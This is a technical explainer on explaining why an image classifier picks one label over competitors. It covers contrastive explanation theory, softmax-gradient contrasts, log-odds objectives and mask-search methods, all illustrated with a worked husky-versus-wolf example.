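# Removing evidence for competing classes to explain why an image classifier chose one label over others

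## What it means to ask why one label was chosen over another

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. The network computes a score for every label and outputs the label with the highest score. ImageNet-1k, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers often use to train and test classifiers, has a thousand labels, many of them dog breeds.

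People who want to know why a network chose a label usually look at a heat map, a coloured overlay that marks the pixels that raised that label's score. But a photograph of a husky may also contain a good deal that suggests a wolf, and a map of the husky evidence does not show why the network chose husky over wolf. One family of heuristic methods removes the evidence for the other labels and treats either what remains or what was removed as the explanation.

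### Scores, probabilities and heat maps

The raw score that a network gives a label is its logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the logit of label k, and the sum runs over all labels. The probabilities add up to one, so one label's probability can rise only if others fall. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities, and the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. This difference is called the logit margin. It is the logit of the target class (the label whose choice needs explaining) minus the logit of a competing class (any other label). *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) explains the margin, whereas most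 methods explain only the target's logit.

The heat map, or saliency map, gives each pixel or region a number for its importance to the output. A mask is cruder and only marks which pixels to keep and which to remove. Some methods search for a mask directly, while others derive one from a saliency map. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) derive masks from a saliency map to test how well the map reflects the classifier's behaviour. They black out the highest-scoring 10% of pixels, run the classifier again, and continue in steps of 10% up to 90%.

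The network requires a full grid of numbers, so the erased pixels must be replaced with other values, called the infill. The infill is often black, but it can also be blur or random noise. Elisha and colleagues tried several infills and saw the same trends with each, which supports their comparison of methods. The choice of infill can still affect the result for a particular picture, since a black patch is also image content and may raise some label's score.

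The same researchers measure the effect of erasure in softmax probabilities because these have fixed bounds and are closer to what the model outputs. The drawback is that each probability depends on every logit. If the probability of husky rises after an erasure, the husky logit may have risen or the wolf logit may have fallen.

### "Why P?" and "why P rather than Q?"

In *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen (1980) shows that the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can be understood in two ways. Someone who asks it may want to know why Adam chose the apple over the other fruit in the garden, or why he ate it instead of handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" answers the second question but not the first. The full form of the question is therefore "why P, in contrast to the other members of X?", where X is a set of alternatives called the contrast class, and a good answer has to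 favour P over the rest of X. Speakers rarely state X because the context makes it obvious.

"Favour" is harder to define. Van Fraassen discusses Bengt Hansson's proposal that an answer is good if, given that answer, P is more probable than the average member of X. But almost everyone who takes vitamin C recovers from a cold, so "she took vitamin C" would count as a good explanation of a recovery even if the vitamin had no effect. The answer has to change the odds, so Van Fraassen compares the odds of P against its alternatives before and after the answer is taken into account, though he admits he is less confident about this part of his theory than the rest.

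A label's own probability is a poor guide to how it compares with any particular competitor. In van Fraassen's illustration there are a thousand alternatives, and ten of them, including P, start with a probability of 0.099 each. The answer then lowers P to 0.090 and moves every other alternative to about 0.001. P is now far more probable than the nine alternatives that had been level with it, although its own probability has fallen. Its odds against each of the remaining 990 have also fallen, from roughly 9,800 to one to roughly 99 to one.

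In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton proposes that a contrastive answer should cite a cause of what happened (the fact) that has no counterpart in the case of what did not happen (the foil). For example, in 1979 the philosopher David Lewis went to Monash University rather than to Oxford. Monash's invitation explains the choice, provided that Oxford had not also invited him. Wanting to be among friends was also a cause of his going to Monash, but it does not explain why he chose Monash over Oxford, because he had friends in both places. Lipton models the rule on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an experimenter compares two cases that differ in only one respect.

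*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) brought these ideas to computer scientists in a survey of work from philosophy and psychology. Its running example is an imaginary program that classifies pictures of arthropods by their features. In the program's table, a beetle has six legs, two eyes, two wings, compound eyes and no stinger. The six legs are enough to explain why the program called something a beetle and not a spider, even though bees and flies have six legs too. A complete answer to "why beetle?" would have to cover all the features. Flies in the table differ from beetles only in having five eyes instead of two, so the number of eyes explains why the program chose beetle over fly.

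Miller also points out that two complete explanations placed side by side do not make a contrastive one, because someone still has to find the difference. Similarly, a viewer shown a husky map beside a wolf map has to find the difference by eye. People also often ask "why P?" with a foil in mind that they do not mention. Reading the question as "why P rather than not-P?" does not solve this, because answering it means giving all the causes of P. A classifier has a definite list of alternatives, though, and the label in second place is a natural guess at the foil.

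An early application to heat maps came from Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*. Their lead example is a photograph of a spoonbill, a pink wading bird. An ordinary heat map for "why spoonbill?" highlights the bird's body, with its shape and colour. Their map for "why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?" highlights the neck, since flamingos have a longer, S-shaped one. They also noticed that most foils are uninformative. If the network labels a dog a bull mastiff, the map highlights the dog's face whether the foil is a golf ball or a minibus, and the same is true for most of the other 999 ImageNet labels. Only a close competitor such as the boxer, another breed of dog, shifts the map to a more specific feature, in this case the snout. These hand-picked pictures show only what such a map can look like, but they fit a condition that Miller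 takes from the philosophical literature, that fact and foil should have largely similar histories if the differences are to stand out.

Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* describes a disagreement between those who hold that all scientific explanations are contrastive and those who hold that none are, along with a compatibilist view that the two sides differ only over language. This dispute matters little for classifiers, because a user who asks why an image was labelled husky rather than wolf has asked a contrastive question whichever view is right.

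Doubts about the difference rule itself matter more. *Rethinking Explanations* (2026) restates the rule in description logics (formal languages for representing knowledge) and finds that citing differences may not be enough to explain the contrast. It adds conditions on how the reasons for fact and foil should resemble each other as well as differ. Real cases, including photographs, usually contain several differences between fact and foil, and Lipton did not say how an explanation should handle them, especially when they work against each other.

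### A husky, a wolf and some snow

For example, a linear classifier might assign one of three labels to a picture with three regions: a dog's face, the snow around it and a collar. Because the classifier is linear, each label's logit is the sum of fixed amounts, one from each region.

| Region | Husky logit | Wolf logit | Cat logit | Husky minus wolf | Husky minus cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 3 | 2 | 0 | +1 | +3 |
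| Snow | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Collar | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0 | +1 | +4.5 |

The classifier gives husky the highest probability, 0.725. A heat map for "why husky?" would use the husky column. It would show the face brightly, the collar less brightly and the snow faintly, and all three regions would appear as evidence for husky.

Erasing the snow, with an infill that adds nothing to any logit, lowers the husky logit from 4.5 to 4.0, as the heat map suggests. But the probability of husky rises to 0.867, because the wolf logit falls three times as far, from 3.5 to 2.0. The next table gives the same calculation for each region.

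| Picture | Husky logit | Wolf logit | P(husky) | P(wolf) | P(cat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.725 | 0.267 | 0.008 |
| Without snow | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Without face | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.100 |
| Without collar | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.493 | 0.493 | 0.015 |

A region can therefore support the chosen label and still count against choosing it over a particular alternative. The snow's contribution is positive for "why husky?" but negative for "why husky rather than wolf?", and both signs are correct. The snow also favours husky over cat, and erasing it cuts those odds from about 90 to one to about 55 to one. This drop in the odds barely affects husky's probability because cat had less than one per cent to begin with.

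The face and the collar contribute equally to husky's lead over wolf, and erasing either one produces a tie. An ordinary heat map would make the face look three times as important as the collar, because it adds three times as much to the husky logit.

Lipton remarks that the ideal experiment for a contrastive question would compare a thing with itself as it might have been. For most events this is impossible, so we look for a similar case to compare instead. With a classifier we can come close by changing the cause and observing the effect, in this case by removing the snow from the picture and running the network again. The arithmetic is this simple only because the classifier is linear and the infill contributes nothing. In a deep network the regions interact, so removing the snow might change how much the face counts.

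### Four roles a region can play

Given a target class and a competing class, one can sort the regions of an image by how much each adds to the two logits. A region is shared if it adds about the same amount to both, as grey fur might for husky and wolf. It is evidence for the target if it adds more to the target's logit, like the collar, and evidence for the competitor if it adds more to the competitor's, like the snow. A region that adds nothing to either logit, such as blank sky, is irrelevant.

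Many regions contain both shared evidence and evidence that favors one class. The face adds 3 to the husky logit and 2 to the wolf logit, so most of its contribution is shared. A region that supports both classes equally adds zero to the margin, as does an irrelevant region, so telling them apart requires looking at the two logits separately. The difference matters because erasing the grey fur would not change the margin between husky and wolf, but would bring both closer to cat.

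Visser and colleagues carry out a similar sorting on a real network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Their "concepts" are recurring visual patterns that an algorithm extracts from the network's internal activity, ten for each class. They split each concept's contribution to the margin into how far it raises the target's logit and how far it lowers the foil's. A concept may then be shared, one-sided (it affects only one logit) or directly contrastive (it raises the target's logit and lowers the foil's). The husky example has no directly contrastive regions, because none of its regions lowers any logit.

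The main example compares the beagle with the English foxhound, a similar hound that the network often confuses with it. One of the beagle's own concepts strongly favoured the foxhound. Another, which ranked high for beagle in general, mattered much less for this pair. Several important concepts raised both logits substantially, so their effects partly cancelled out. Against the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with the beagle less often, more of the same concepts favoured the beagle. A concept's role therefore depends on which two labels are compared, and the example suggests that some pairs are hard to tell apart because the network has less evidence to separate them. The comparison is somewhat one-sided because all ten concepts come from the beagle class, so a pattern typical only of foxhounds may be missing.

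A feature's role can also change with how broad the labels are. Elisha and colleagues note that fur texture may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the picture shows a dog rather than a cat.

The four roles help clarify what the heuristic should remove. "The evidence for wolf" could mean whatever adds most to the wolf logit. In the example, the face adds 2 and the snow adds 1.5, so a method that removed regions in that order would delete the husky's face first, leaving husky and wolf tied at 0.450 each. Lipton describes the same mistake with a car that belches black smoke. Many causes of the smoke also make the car run normally, so a mechanic who eliminates one of them may stop the engine. Asking why the car smokes instead of running normally is more likely to lead to the fault.

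Competing evidence is better defined as content that raises a competing class's score more than the target's. Under this definition, only the snow counts as competing evidence and is removed. The face and collar remain and explain why the classifier chose husky over wolf, while the snow explains why husky's score did not exceed wolf's by more.

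## What the mathematics says about subtracting the other classes

Many heat maps are built from a gradient, the list of rates at which a score changes as each pixel changes. The score can be the target class's logit or its probability, and the two can produce conflicting maps. In the husky example, erasing the snow lowered the husky logit but raised the husky probability, so the snow counts for husky on the logit map and against it on the probability map. The maps differ because the gradient of the probability already has the competing classes subtracted from it.

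### The gradient of a probability

Let t be the target class and k any competing class. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, differentiate the softmax formula. When the target's own logit rises slightly, p_t rises at the rate p_t(1 − p_t). When a competing logit z_k rises, p_t falls at the rate p_t p_k. A pixel usually affects all the logits at once, so the chain rule adds up the effects (∇ stands for the gradient):

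∇p_t = p_t(1 − p_t) ∇z_t − Σ_{k≠t} p_t p_k ∇z_k

Taking p_t(1 − p_t) outside a bracket gives

∇p_t = p_t(1 − p_t) [ ∇z_t − Σ_{k≠t} w_k ∇z_k ], where w_k = p_k / (1 − p_t)

The competing classes have a total probability of 1 − p_t, so w_k = p_k / (1 − p_t) is class k's share of that total, and the shares add up to one. The softmax denominators cancel, which leaves w_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_{j≠t} exp(z_j). This is the softmax over every class except the target.

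The term in brackets is the target's gradient minus a weighted sum of its competitors' gradients. Wang and Wang (2022) call this the weighted contrast in *Why Not Other Classes?* and prove that using it with gradient methods is equivalent to explaining the probability. The factor in front is positive and the same for every pixel, so it changes the map's overall brightness but not its pattern. Explaining the probability rather than the logit therefore subtracts competing evidence automatically.

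In the husky example, suppose each region can fade gradually and its contributions shrink in proportion. The gradient of a logit with respect to a region's strength is then that region's contribution to that logit. Of the probability not assigned to husky, 97% goes to wolf and 3% to cat. The face scores 3 − 0.97 × 2 = 1.06, the snow 0.5 − 0.97 × 1.5 = −0.96 and the collar 1. Multiplying these scores by p_t(1 − p_t) = 0.199 gives the gradient of the probability: 0.21 for the face, −0.19 for the snow and 0.20 for the collar.

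*ECSEL* (2026), which describes a classifier built from explicit formulas, gives the same result in another form. A feature raises a class's probability only if its effect on that class's logit exceeds its average effect on all the logits, weighted by the class probabilities. The snow adds 0.5 to the husky logit, which is less than its weighted average effect of 0.76, so it does not raise husky's probability.

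With only two classes, the competing class has a weight of one, so the bracketed term is the gradient of the difference between the two logits. Many two-class networks have a single output. Wang and Wang show that training such a network is equivalent to training the difference between two outputs, so its one logit already contrasts the two classes. The problem arises when each class has its own logit, because a method can then explain one and ignore the rest.

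Many methods explain the target class's logit. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide credit for a prediction among its inputs, still take this logit as the quantity to explain when there are several classes. Wang and Wang point out that classifiers written in PyTorch, a popular programming library, usually output logits, so standard tools often explain the logit even when the method was designed for probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) treats the choice of output as one of two common factors that distort comparisons between heat-map methods.

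One backward pass from the probability computes the weighted contrast, so there is no need to compute a separate map for every class. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) remark in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* that people had often started from the probability before, and they see Wang and Wang's contribution as showing what that backward pass computes.

### Log-odds reward weaker competitors

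The odds of the target are its probability divided by that of all its competitors together. Both have the same softmax denominator, so the odds are exp(z_t) / Σ_{k≠t} exp(z_k). Taking the logarithm gives

log( p_t / (1 − p_t) ) = z_t − log Σ_{k≠t} exp(z_k)

*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) derives this identity for an image classifier and notes that statisticians call the log-odds the "logit", while deep-learning researchers use that word for z_t alone. The last term, the log-sum-exp, acts like a soft maximum. It is at least as large as the highest competing logit, and only slightly larger when one competitor is far ahead. For the husky it is 3.53, just above the wolf logit of 3.5, so the log-odds are 4.5 − 3.53 = 0.97.

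The log-odds rise when the target's logit increases or a competitor's logit decreases. Adding 1 to the husky logit raises them by 1. Subtracting 1 from the wolf logit raises them almost as much, by 0.95, but subtracting 1 from the cat logit raises them by only 0.02. A search for image changes that raise the log-odds will therefore favor removing wolf evidence, whereas a search that raises only the husky logit does not account for the wolf logit.

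The gradient of the log-odds is the bracket from the previous derivation, with no extra factor. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which traces language models' predictions back to their training data, uses the same algebra to show that the gradient of the log-probability is the bracket times 1 − p_t. For any one picture, the gradients of the probability, its logarithm and the log-odds therefore have the same pattern at different strengths. Lerma and Lucas suggested the log-probability as a third option and, in a few trials, saw almost no difference from the plain probability except with a method that adds up gradients from several versions of the picture. Both results follow from the algebra, because the factor is constant within a picture but varies from one version to the next.

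### Adding the same thing to every logit

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) presents a further argument against single-logit maps. Adding the same function g of the image to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged for every image but changes each logit's gradient by ∇g. Because g can be any function, two classifiers that always give the same probabilities can have completely different logit maps.

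For example, suppose the snow adds an extra 5 to each of the three logits, so that it contributes 5.5 to husky, 6.5 to wolf and 5 to cat. A map of the husky logit would show the snow as by far the strongest evidence for husky, although the classifier gives the same probabilities as before, with or without snow in the picture. The snow still adds 1 more to wolf than to husky. Lerma and Lucas, in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023), built such a shift into a real image classifier and moved its logit heat maps to an irrelevant corner of the picture without changing its outputs or probability maps.

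The argument proves that a classifier's predictions do not determine its logit maps, but not that the logit maps of ordinary networks are arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret were puzzled that these maps usually look sensible, and they suggest that a logit also roughly measures how typical a picture is of its class. When they trained networks to make this measure more accurate, the gradients became more structured and explained more, and making it less accurate had the opposite effect. If they are right, a husky logit map may show what makes the picture look like a typical husky, which may not be what distinguishes a husky from a wolf.

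Lerma and Lucas think a harmful shift might also arise by accident, because nothing in training would remove it. This seems unlikely for an ordinary network. Their formulas show that the standard training loss changes with logit k at the rate p_k − y_k, where y_k is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. These rates add up to zero over all the labels. If the last layer is linear, plain gradient descent therefore leaves the sum of the labels' weight vectors at its small random starting value. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks the sum further. Some other training algorithms do not preserve the sum exactly.

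Evidence such as grey fur, which a few similar labels share, is a more practical concern. Training is likely to keep it because it separates huskies and wolves from cats and minibuses, but it will still be bright on a husky logit map, even when someone wants to know why the classifier chose husky over wolf.

### Three ways to choose what to subtract

Wang and Wang compare their weighted contrast with two older ones. The mean contrast subtracts the average over all competing classes, and the max contrast subtracts only the competitor with the highest logit. In all three, the weights on the competitors add up to one, so anything added equally to every logit cancels. They differ in how they divide that weight, as the husky example shows.

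| Region | Husky logit alone | Minus the average | Minus the strongest competitor | Minus the weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.06 |
| Snow | 0.5 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.96 |
| Collar | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average gives wolf and cat equal weight, although the classifier assigns wolf 33 times the probability of cat. It therefore makes the face seem twice as important as the collar, and the snow only slightly harmful.

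The average was used before the weighted sum. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) introduced DeepLIFT in *Not Just a Black Box*, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input. They noticed that an input feeding every class equally has no effect after the softmax, so they removed such inputs by subtracting the mean weight over all classes. The later version, in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), subtracts the mean contribution instead. DeepLIFT includes the target class in the mean, which only multiplies the result by (n − 1)/n for n classes, compared with leaving it out.

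With many labels, this correction does very little beyond removing what all classes share. Suppose the husky classifier had 997 more labels, with logits fixed at −20 so that they receive almost no probability. The average would then give wolf a weight of 1/999. The face would score 3.00 and the snow 0.50, as on the plain husky map, so the snow would again count in husky's favour. The weighted sum would still give the face 1.06 and the snow −0.96.

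In a real network the other labels do respond to the image, but their positive and negative contributions largely cancel. The training argument above gives a reason to expect this, since the average label's last-layer weights stay close to zero. Wang and Wang saw this in a classifier of 200 bird species, where the average map was almost identical to the original, and Eriksson and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same result.

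Subtracting only the strongest competitor clearly answers "why husky rather than wolf?" but leaves out every other class. The maps for the top two classes are exact opposites, since each is the other's strongest competitor. In one of Wang and Wang's pictures, a bird's head supported both the first and the third most likely species, and the third more strongly. The weighted map showed this, but the max map could not because it left out the third species. The max map can also change abruptly when two competitors are nearly tied, because a tiny change in the picture can switch which one is subtracted, whereas the weighted sum shifts gradually between them.

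Dividing the competing logits by a number T before calculating the weights connects all three. T = 1 gives the weighted sum, and the result approaches the strongest competitor as T gets smaller and the average as T gets larger. The weighted sum therefore depends on the network's confidence as well as its ranking of the labels. Halving every logit in the husky example leaves the ranking unchanged but lowers wolf's weight from 0.97 to 0.85. If the network is overconfident, the subtraction will concentrate on one competitor more than the network's reliability justifies.

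### Confident predictions

The factor p_t(1 − p_t) is largest, at 0.25, when the probability is one half. It falls to about 0.01 at a probability of 0.99 and 0.001 at 0.999. This matters little within one map, because a display can rescale the colours. But in 32-bit arithmetic, p_t rounds to exactly 1 once the log-odds exceed about 17, which makes the factor zero. Comparisons between pictures are distorted at much lower log-odds. *Deep Relevance Regularization* (2019), a paper on classifying tumours, uses heat maps during training to make a network rely on fewer inputs. With probability maps, this would most strongly constrain the model on samples near 50%, where it most needs to be flexible, so the paper recommends logits.

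Lerma and Lucas also recommend logits for methods that are prone to vanishing gradients, and probabilities for most others. Using the log-odds avoids this choice. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* shows that the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the logits has a length between 1 and √2, however confident the model is. A program can calculate the log-odds directly from the logits, without rounding the probability first.

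Eriksson and colleagues report that confident predictions can also weaken the contrast between classes. When the second most likely class had almost no probability, their weighted maps looked the same as the original ones. The weights still add up to one in this case, but they may be spread over many unlikely classes whose contributions partly cancel. Eriksson and colleagues also found that classes with higher logits tend to have larger gradients, so a dominant target's gradient may be three or four times as large as the others, which makes the subtraction small by comparison. This is a problem when the model is confidently wrong, because the user wants to know why it didn't choose the correct label, which may have a tiny share of the weight.

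### Small changes and large ones

A gradient describes the effect of fading a region very slightly, which may differ from the effect of removing it. The probability gradient predicts that erasing the snow will raise husky's probability by 0.19, but the actual rise is 0.14. For erasing the face, it predicts a fall of 0.21, but the actual fall is 0.275. The log-odds gradient is proportionally closer for the snow, with a predicted rise of 0.96 and an actual rise of 0.90. The softmax alone causes these errors, since the example's logits are linear. In a deep network the logits are nonlinear too, and the errors can be much larger.

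Integrated Gradients is meant to solve this problem by averaging gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one. Wang and Wang include it in their equivalence because, in certain networks without constant terms, it reduces to multiplying each input by its gradient. This holds for the logits, but if the method explains the probability or the log-odds, the weights on the competitors change along the path. In the husky example, all three logits are zero for a blank picture, so wolf and cat start with equal weight and wolf reaches 97% only at the end. Applying it to the log-odds gives 1.38 for the face, −0.72 for the snow and 1 for the collar. These results lie between the average and the weighted sum.

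The equivalence also requires the heat-map method to be linear in the output it explains, so that subtracting the maps gives the same result as subtracting the outputs and then making a map. Grad-CAM, a popular method that adds up a network's internal feature maps with weights taken from gradients, is linear until its last step, which sets negative values to zero. Wang and Wang removed this step. If they had kept it, a husky map would show the snow as blank, as if it were irrelevant.

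Setting negative values to zero before the subtraction causes a different error. Suppose a blue eye lowers the wolf logit by 2 and doesn't affect the husky logit. The eye increases husky's lead over wolf by 2, but both rectified maps are zero there, so their difference is zero too. Eriksson and colleagues had a related problem with FullGrad, a method that takes absolute values. When they removed that step to make the method linear, its maps were entirely negative, and they had to rescale them before any contrast was visible.

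### The choice of competitor

Even where the equivalence is exact, the result depends on which classes the user compares. The snow counts against husky when the alternative is wolf, but in its favour when the alternative is cat. The weighted map's −0.96 combines the comparisons with all the competitors in proportion to their probabilities, so it almost entirely reflects the comparison with wolf.

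Wang and Wang note that the weighted contrast can also be restricted to any subset of classes. For example, a user could compare husky with all the wild dogs on the list by calculating the softmax weights over those labels alone. With a single competitor, the contrast is the gradient of the logit margin, and it works even if that competitor has almost no probability. The husky-minus-cat margin is therefore a better way to explain why the network did not choose cat than the general map, where cat has only 3% of the weight.

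## Searching for the pixels that keep or destroy a label

A mask search removes part of the picture, runs the classifier on the rest, and adjusts the mask over many rounds until it finds a small set of pixels that keeps the label or whose removal destroys it. Because it tests large changes directly, it avoids the errors that come from using gradients to predict their effects. The result is an edited picture, which anyone can feed back into the classifier to check the score.

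Most of these searches track the score of one label and were not designed to explain why that label beat another. They still have to account for competing evidence, because a label's softmax probability can rise when a competing label's logit falls.

### Deletion and preservation

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, wrote the search as an optimisation problem. A mask m gives each pixel of the picture x a value between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it with infill. The edited picture is Φ(x; m), and f_c is the classifier's score for class c. The deletion objective looks for the smallest removal that makes the score fall:

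m* = argmin_m [ λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(Φ(x; m)) ]

The term ‖1 − m‖₁ adds up how much the mask removes, and λ sets the price of removing a pixel. The preservation objective looks for the smallest part of the picture that keeps the score high:

m* = argmin_m [ λ‖m‖₁ − f_c(Φ(x; m)) ]

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, too many to try every combination. Fong and Vedaldi let the mask take intermediate values and improve it by gradient descent, usually for 300 steps. They use a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells, penalise jagged outlines and shift the picture slightly at each step, so that the result does not depend on a few exact pixel values. They replace the removed pixels with the average colour, random noise or, in most experiments, a heavy blur. The score is usually the softmax probability.

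The two objectives can pick very different regions. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, show a photograph of seals in which part of one seal's face, with its whiskers, is enough for the classifier to predict "seal" with over 90% confidence. Destroying the label takes a much larger mask that covers all the evidence for seals. By contrast, Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that deletion generally needed fewer pixels than preservation, since damaging a few details can be enough to lose a label.

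Dabkowski and Gal want one mask that does both jobs, so they minimise a sum of four terms:

L(M) = λ₁TV(M) + λ₂AV(M) − log f_c(Φ(X, M)) + λ₃ f_c(Φ(X, 1 − M))^λ₄

TV(M) measures how much neighbouring mask values differ, and AV(M) is the mask's average value, so these terms favour smooth, small masks. The logarithm rewards a high probability when only the marked region remains. The last term penalises a high probability when the marked region is removed. A second network, trained to produce the mask in a single pass, replaces the separate search for each picture and processes more than a hundred pictures per second.

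### All eight masks of the husky picture

The husky example has only three regions, so it has only eight masks. The infill again adds nothing to any logit.

| Regions kept | P(husky) | P(wolf) | P(cat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Face | 0.705 | 0.260 | 0.035 |
| Snow | 0.231 | 0.629 | 0.140 |
| Collar | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 |
| Face and snow | 0.493 | 0.493 | 0.015 |
| Face and collar | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
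| Snow and collar | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.100 |
| All three | 0.725 | 0.267 | 0.008 |

Preservation for husky keeps the face and the collar, which together give husky 0.867. The full picture gives it only 0.725, so the search drops the snow even when λ, the penalty for each region kept, is zero. If λ is above about 0.16, the penalty for keeping the collar exceeds what the collar adds to husky, and the search keeps only the face. Above about 0.37, it keeps nothing.

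Deletion for husky removes the face and collar but keeps the snow, which lowers husky to 0.231. Removing the snow too would raise husky to 0.333, so the search keeps it even when removal carries no penalty. Dabkowski and Gal's objective, which combines deletion and preservation, also marks the face and collar but not the snow. With the weights from their ImageNet experiments, and without the small terms for size and smoothness, marking the face and collar gives the lowest total, 3.37, compared with 3.92 for the whole picture and 4.28 for the face alone.

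Preservation can also be run for a label the classifier did not choose. For wolf, it keeps only the snow and raises wolf's probability from 0.267 to 0.629. It leaves out the face, which helps husky more than wolf. If the search maximised the wolf logit instead, it would keep both the face and the snow, and husky and wolf would tie at 0.493. A search that maximised the husky logit would keep all three regions, including the snow. The objectives separate the snow from the other regions only because they use softmax probabilities, which depend on how the labels' logits compare.

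### Where the competing evidence goes

Suppose the picture also contains a patch of blank sky that adds nothing to any logit. Preservation for husky then removes the sky because it takes up space, and the snow because it takes up space and helps wolf. A viewer sees a face and a collar on an empty background and cannot tell that the snow counted against husky while the sky did not matter. Wagner and colleagues define what preservation removes as "irrelevant, not supporting" information, which covers both kinds.

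Preservation for the chosen label therefore removes the competing evidence but does not show it. Deletion for the chosen label does not show it either, because it leaves both the snow and the sky untouched. Preservation for wolf removes the sky and keeps the snow, so it does show the competing evidence. Someone who wants to know why the classifier chose husky over wolf can run preservation for both labels and compare the results.

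The search can also remove evidence that supports the label. When the penalty for each region kept is high, the collar is removed along with the snow. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) shows this for photographs with several copies of the same object, such as a basket of strawberries. One strawberry can be enough for the label, so the paper's preservation search often marks only one or a few. A missing region may therefore be competing, irrelevant or redundant. Putting the region back distinguishes these cases. In the husky picture, restoring the sky leaves husky at 0.867, while restoring the snow lowers it to 0.725.

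Searching for another label produces a mask for only some labels. In the husky picture, a search for cat keeps nothing, because every region lowers cat's probability below the 0.333 that it gets from a blank picture. Dabkowski and Gal's fast network also learned to return an empty mask for labels that do not belong to the picture, because they requested such a label in 30% of its training examples and penalised only the size of the mask. This training stops the network from simply marking the main object whatever label is requested, but it probably also makes the network less likely to mark the snow when someone asks about wolf.

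### Raising a score or matching it

The score rises from 0.725 to 0.867 because the search looks for the highest possible score. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) favours removing competing evidence more strongly. Its method, FIDO, maximises the log-odds instead of the probability. Dropping the snow raises husky's log-odds from 0.97 to 1.87. The log-odds can also rise substantially when the probability is already close to 1, so FIDO can go on removing competing evidence from confident predictions, where the older objective can barely increase.

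Trędowicz and colleagues ask instead for the original score. Their method, SEAMS, minimises the squared difference between the classifier's output for the edited picture and its output for the full one, plus a penalty on the size of the mask. When the output is the probability of class c, the objective is

(p_c(edited) − p_c(original))² + λα

where α is a budget that limits how much of the picture the mask can keep. The search averages the squared difference over random crops, rotations and colour changes of the edited picture. A mask that pushes the probability above its original value now costs as much as one that falls short by the same amount.

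In the husky picture, matching 0.725 gives a different answer from maximising. The face and collar together overshoot by 0.142, while the face alone gives 0.705, only 0.020 too low. The search therefore keeps just the face unless the penalty for keeping pixels is very small, or so large that it keeps nothing. The collar adds 1 to husky's lead over wolf and the snow takes 1 away, so dropping both leaves the lead unchanged. Matching avoids an inflated score, but here it hides both the competing evidence from the snow and the evidence from the collar that offset it.

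SEAMS can also search for the evidence for a competing class. Its clearest example is a photograph of an ice-cream sundae with chocolate drizzle, for which the classifier gave "ice cream" a probability of 0.47 and "chocolate sauce" 0.44. Trędowicz and colleagues ran the same search once for each label. The mask for ice cream concentrated on the white scoop, with a budget of 1.6% of the picture, and the mask for chocolate sauce picked out the brown drizzle, with a budget of 1.4%. The masks show where the evidence for each label lies, but testing whether the drizzle lowered the probability of ice cream would take another run with the drizzle removed.

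The sundae suits this method because the two labels were almost tied. Searching for pixels that reproduce a competitor's score reveals little when that score is low. In the husky picture, wolf starts at 0.267, and keeping only the face gives it 0.260. Keeping only the snow gives 0.629, which is far too high to match the original score, so SEAMS would reject the mask that best shows the evidence for wolf. For an unlikely competitor in a classifier with a thousand labels, even an empty mask may come close to the original score. Maximising a label's score makes more sense for finding what favours it when it lost clearly.

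Trędowicz and colleagues also saw signs of competing evidence in the heat maps of other methods. They removed pixels from least to most important and filled the gaps with estimates based on nearby pixels. SEAMS recovered the full picture's probability with about 20% of the pixels, and its curve then stayed flat. The curves for maps with negative values, such as those from Integrated Gradients, kept rising past that level, which the researchers attributed to the removal of counter-evidence. On one network, with 10% of the pixels kept, the average probability was 74.2% for SEAMS and 51.0% for Integrated Gradients. Averaged over the whole range, Integrated Gradients was slightly ahead, at 83.1 compared with 80.2. A method that maps negative evidence can thus do better on this measure by raising the probability above its original value, so an increase does not necessarily mean the explanation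 is more faithful.

### Sufficient, necessary and complete sets

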